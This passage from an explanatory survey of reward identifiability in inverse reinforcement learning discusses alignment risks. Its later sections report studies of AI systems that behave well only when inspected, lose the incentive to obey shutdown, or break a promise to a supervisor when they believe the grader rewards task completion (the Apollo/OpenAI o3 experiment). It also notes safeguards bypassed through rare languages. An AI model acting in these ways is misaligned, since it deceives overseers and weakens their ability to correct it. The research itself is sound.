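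Someone who has the feasible set must still choose a policy. One option is to minimize the worst-case loss, as in the example of Alice's preferences. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the reward that minimizes this loss may lie outside the feasible set. For planning in a new environment, the worst case is generally hard to compute and depends on how large the rewards are allowed to be. Suppose the observer has watched the MCE agent in the original world and plans to go to work in the swapped variant. The loss from this plan is at most 1.4 if all rewards lie between −1 and 1, but can reach 95 if they can lie anywhere between −10 and 10.

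The other option is to do well on average. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the best average return is optimal for the average reward. Lazzati and Metelli use a prior that gives every policy the same total weight and treats positive and negative state values symmetrically. The unknown values then average out to zero, which leaves simple formulas. Up to scale and a constant, the average is the pay-as-seen reward for an optimal agent, log π for an MCE agent, and the advantages for a Boltzmann-rational agent.

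These averages are easy to estimate from demonstrations, and all three give the right optimal policy in the original environment. In a new environment, an agent that optimizes them tends to repeat the demonstrator's actions, and of the three only log π sends an optimal agent to work in the swapped variant. Giving every policy equal weight doesn't justify these averages either. Once the observer knows the policy, the average depends only on how the prior divides weight among the rewards that fit that policy, and treating state values symmetrically is one of many ways to divide it. So far the formulas apply only to environments with finitely many states.

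## Whether unidentified rewards are a serious obstacle for alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. If a system learns what people want as a reward function, the unidentified part of that reward might never matter, or it might determine what the system does. Researchers disagree about how serious this is, partly because they have different uses of the reward in mind.

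### The case that the ambiguity is mostly harmless

Skalse concludes that noisy demonstrations leave little ambiguity as long as the observer uses the learned reward in the environment it came from. The argument relies on a theorem that unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational or MCE agent determine how the true reward ranks every policy in that environment. Most kinds of comparison also determine this ranking. The second premise is that a developer needs only the correct ranking in that environment, because it identifies the best policy and shows which of two imperfect policies is better.

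The theorem is correct, so a critic has to question its assumptions:

- The data cover every state the agent can reach. Real data have gaps, and Fluri and colleagues showed that a reward model with a low average error on its data can still produce high regret.
- The behavioral model is right. For people, it never exactly is.
- The dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. A developer who wants a system to do something new usually can't promise this.

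A correct ranking is also not always enough. Weighing one person's interests against another's requires the scale of each person's reward as well.

### Situations unlike the training data

The more worried argument runs as follows:

1. Capable AI systems will act in situations that their training data do not cover.
2. The data leave open what the learned reward should be in those situations.
3. Whatever fills that gap will then determine how the systems behave.

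There is already evidence for the first premise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that safeguards developers add after initial training may not work for all inputs. For example, users can sometimes bypass them by writing in a language that is uncommon in the training data. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behavior becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with a different goal may behave well whenever doing so serves that goal. It also describes current evidence of deliberate scheming by AI systems as limited and often anecdotal.

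Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the worry as an identifiability problem. Suppose an inspector visits the two-state world, and the agent always goes to work during inspections. One possible reward function rewards the agent whenever it is at work, and another does so only while the inspector is there. Both predict the same behavior in every inspection, so more inspections could not tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro proves more generally that if a system's behavior can depend on signs that somebody is testing it, good test results show only that it belongs to the class of policies that behave well in tests, and these may behave quite differently elsewhere. The result is conditional, and does not establish how often real systems depend on such signs.

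The transfer theorems support the second premise. If the dynamics change at all, some pairs of rewards that fit the old behavior are as far apart as the STARC distance allows, so they can't both be close to the true reward. But the theorems don't show that a learning algorithm would choose a bad reward, and a small change in the dynamics does serious damage only if rewards can be very large.

The theorems also assume that the states stay the same. The data don't restrict the reward of a state that never came up in training, so the observer has to assume that the new state resembles the old ones in the ways that matter. All of machine learning relies on assumptions like this. An image classifier's training pictures don't logically determine the correct label for a new picture, but the classifier usually gets it right.

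Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, accordingly treat alignment as the question of whether success on the training requirements extends to requirements the system has not encountered. They work out how much independent evaluation is needed for rigorous evidence of alignment across the requirements a developer has represented. They leave open when learning will generalize beyond the training requirements, which is what the argument for worrying is about. The comparison with image classifiers is also too reassuring in one respect, because a classifier has no influence over which pictures it receives, while a system that maximizes a learned reward steers toward situations where that reward is highest, including those where it is too high by mistake.

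### Errors in the behavioral model

A third view is that misspecification is a bigger problem than ambiguity, because a wrong behavioral model can mislead an observer even in the original environment, with unlimited data. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors are harmless for the standard models. An error is harmless if the demonstrator behaves just as someone who fit the assumed model would with an equivalent reward. For example, a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred reward.

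| Assumed model | When the inferred optimal policies are still right | When the whole ranking is still right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | never | never |
| Boltzmann-rational | the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | only β is wrong |
| MCE | the error amounts to a change in the reward that preserves its optimal policies | only the weight of the randomness bonus is wrong |

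Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state world is the epsilon-greedy agent from earlier, which takes the best action 90 percent of the time in both states. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 calculates log-odds of 2.2 in each state and concludes that each mistake loses 2.2. The inferred reward is, up to shaping, the pay-as-seen reward multiplied by 2.2. It has the right optimal policy, but it ranks the shuttler above the procrastinator.

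Errors about how people value the future can be worse. Suppose moving from home has a reward of −0.5 and the other rewards are as before. Going to work is still the best plan, with a return of 8.5. A person who chooses noisily and thinks only about the current step would stay at home 62 percent of the time. An observer who assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational with γ = 0.9 would conclude that staying at home is better, and a system that acted on this would lose the whole 8.5.

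*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives a similar example of a person in a grid who looks at most four steps ahead. The person heads for a reward at the bottom because the better one at the top is too far away to see. An observer who assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational infers that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong behavioral model harmed reward inference far more than irrationality did. Irrationality sometimes made the reward easier to infer.

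Thinking only one step ahead is an extreme case, but Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny error in the assumed dynamics or discount factor can put the inferred reward at least half the maximum STARC distance from the true one. They also proved that no continuous behavioral model is robust to arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy. For example, the earlier rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for staying at work rank all policies in opposite orders, but a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 would stay at work 50.5 percent of the time under one and 49.8 percent under the other. A slight error in the observed policy could therefore reverse the inferred ranking. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards this close to zero, which people are unlikely to have, and suggest excluding them.

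*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) agrees about the worst case, and constructs small biases in behavior that make the error arbitrarily large. But it also shows that, under assumptions that Hong et al. consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Better models of people would then reliably produce better rewards. The disagreement is mainly about whether real human biases resemble the constructed ones, which a theorem can't settle.

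Skalse cites a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that learning the behavioral model from the same data as the reward always allows absurd solutions, and that a preference for simple explanations does not rule them out. In the two-state world, for instance, an agent that chooses the best policy for the true reward behaves the same way as an agent that has the opposite reward and always chooses the worst policy for it.

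### Uncertainty as a reason to ask

Some researchers see remaining uncertainty about the reward as useful. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyzed a game in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the robot is unsure whether its action would help and the person knows, waiting is on average at least as good as either alternative, because the person will stop the action if it would do harm and allow it otherwise.

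The same reasoning applies in the swapped variant of the two-state world. Suppose a system has watched an optimal agent in the original world and considers the true reward and the pay-as-seen reward equally likely. It is now at home and can ask which reward is right before it acts.

| Plan | Return under the true reward | Return under the pay-as-seen reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to work | 9 | 9 | 9 |
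| Remain at home | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Ask, then do what is best | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |

The system should therefore ask if asking reduces the reward by less than 0.5. An algorithm that used only the pay-as-seen reward would stay at home and assign no value to asking.

The main objection is that the system asks only when it expects, based on its own model, that the answer will be worth having. If it were 99 percent sure of the pay-as-seen reward, it would expect to gain only 0.09 by asking, even if it was wrong and about to lose 9. If its model ruled out the true reward, it would expect to gain nothing by asking and would treat an instruction to go to work as a mistake. In 2018, Ryan Carey constructed cases where an error in a system's reward model removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Human error also weakens the incentive to ask. In the example, if the person answered wrongly more than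 10 percent of the time, the system would do better on average to go to work without asking.

Non-identifiability is a partial reply, because more demonstrations of the same kind can never make a system certain about the unidentified part of the reward. But how uncertain the system remains depends on its prior. A designer would have to make sure that the prior gives the true reward a non-negligible probability, and that people can answer questions that distinguish that reward from the alternatives.

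### Inferring what a trained model is pursuing

Developers usually know what reward they used to train a model, but not what goal the model has acquired. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, but the two goals produce the same behavior as long as the coin stays at the right end.

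Several studies have applied IRL to language models to infer what their training rewarded. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to make two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, less toxic. They looked for a reward that scored non-toxic answers from the trained models above toxic answers from the originals. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or not with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5 percent for the larger one (the abstract gives a maximum of 85). When they trained the smaller model again on its recovered reward, it produced toxic text about as rarely as after the original training.

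The recovered rewards were not unique. For the smaller model, eight versions of the recovered reward saved during one training run had similarly high scores, but some mainly penalized toxic text and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength because they think it reflects the variability of human preferences. That is doubtful here, since the original reward came from a single toxicity classifier. The variety more likely arose because the data were consistent with several different rewards.

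Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. They update it in rounds and treat its narrowing as evidence that the ambiguity is decreasing. They also use it to flag unfamiliar prompts where the inferred reward is unreliable. This is more cautious, but their approximation treats the weights on different features as independent, which can hide the ambiguity they want to measure. Suppose any two compared answers differ by the same amount in insults as in exclamation marks. The data then provide information only about the sum of the two weights. Suppose also that each weight has a prior variance of 1, which the data would reduce to 0.01 if the other weight were known. The approximation then gives the difference between the weights a variance of 0.02, when the correct variance is still 2.

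More varied data can reduce the ambiguity. *Learning from Failures* (2025) reports that emphasizing a model's failures shrinks the set of rewards that fit. But finding a reward that fits does not show that the model is pursuing it. The formula behind DPO implies that any fine-tuned language model π is optimal for the reward λ log(π/π_ref) with a KL penalty of weight λ, whatever caused its behavior. These studies can distinguish a model that avoids toxic text from one that does not. To distinguish the first model from one that avoids whatever a toxicity classifier would penalize, they need data that include text the classifier gets wrong.

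### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An experiment published in July 2026 by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI created such cases. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave identically. More varied training may not separate them either, because a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts the grader gets a high reward in every new situation.

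Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents covered both the grader and the users because a model told only about the grader's preferences might infer that users shared them. If each copy then wrote code in the style its supposed grader preferred, the model was more sensitive to the grader's wishes than to the users'.

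They first tried the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four tests. They then applied it to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

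In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If the late model had seen only the documents about a grader that rewards honesty, it would have looked fairly trustworthy. The second copy shows that its honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted.

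This is direct evidence that similar good behavior can come from different goals, and that a well-chosen intervention can distinguish some of them. In IRL terms, the researchers added a second environment in which the candidate rewards predict different behavior. But the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. More capable models might also notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

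Some goals remain indistinguishable even in this experiment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. Højmark and colleagues point out that their test doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A model that values approval only as a means would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect what it cares about.
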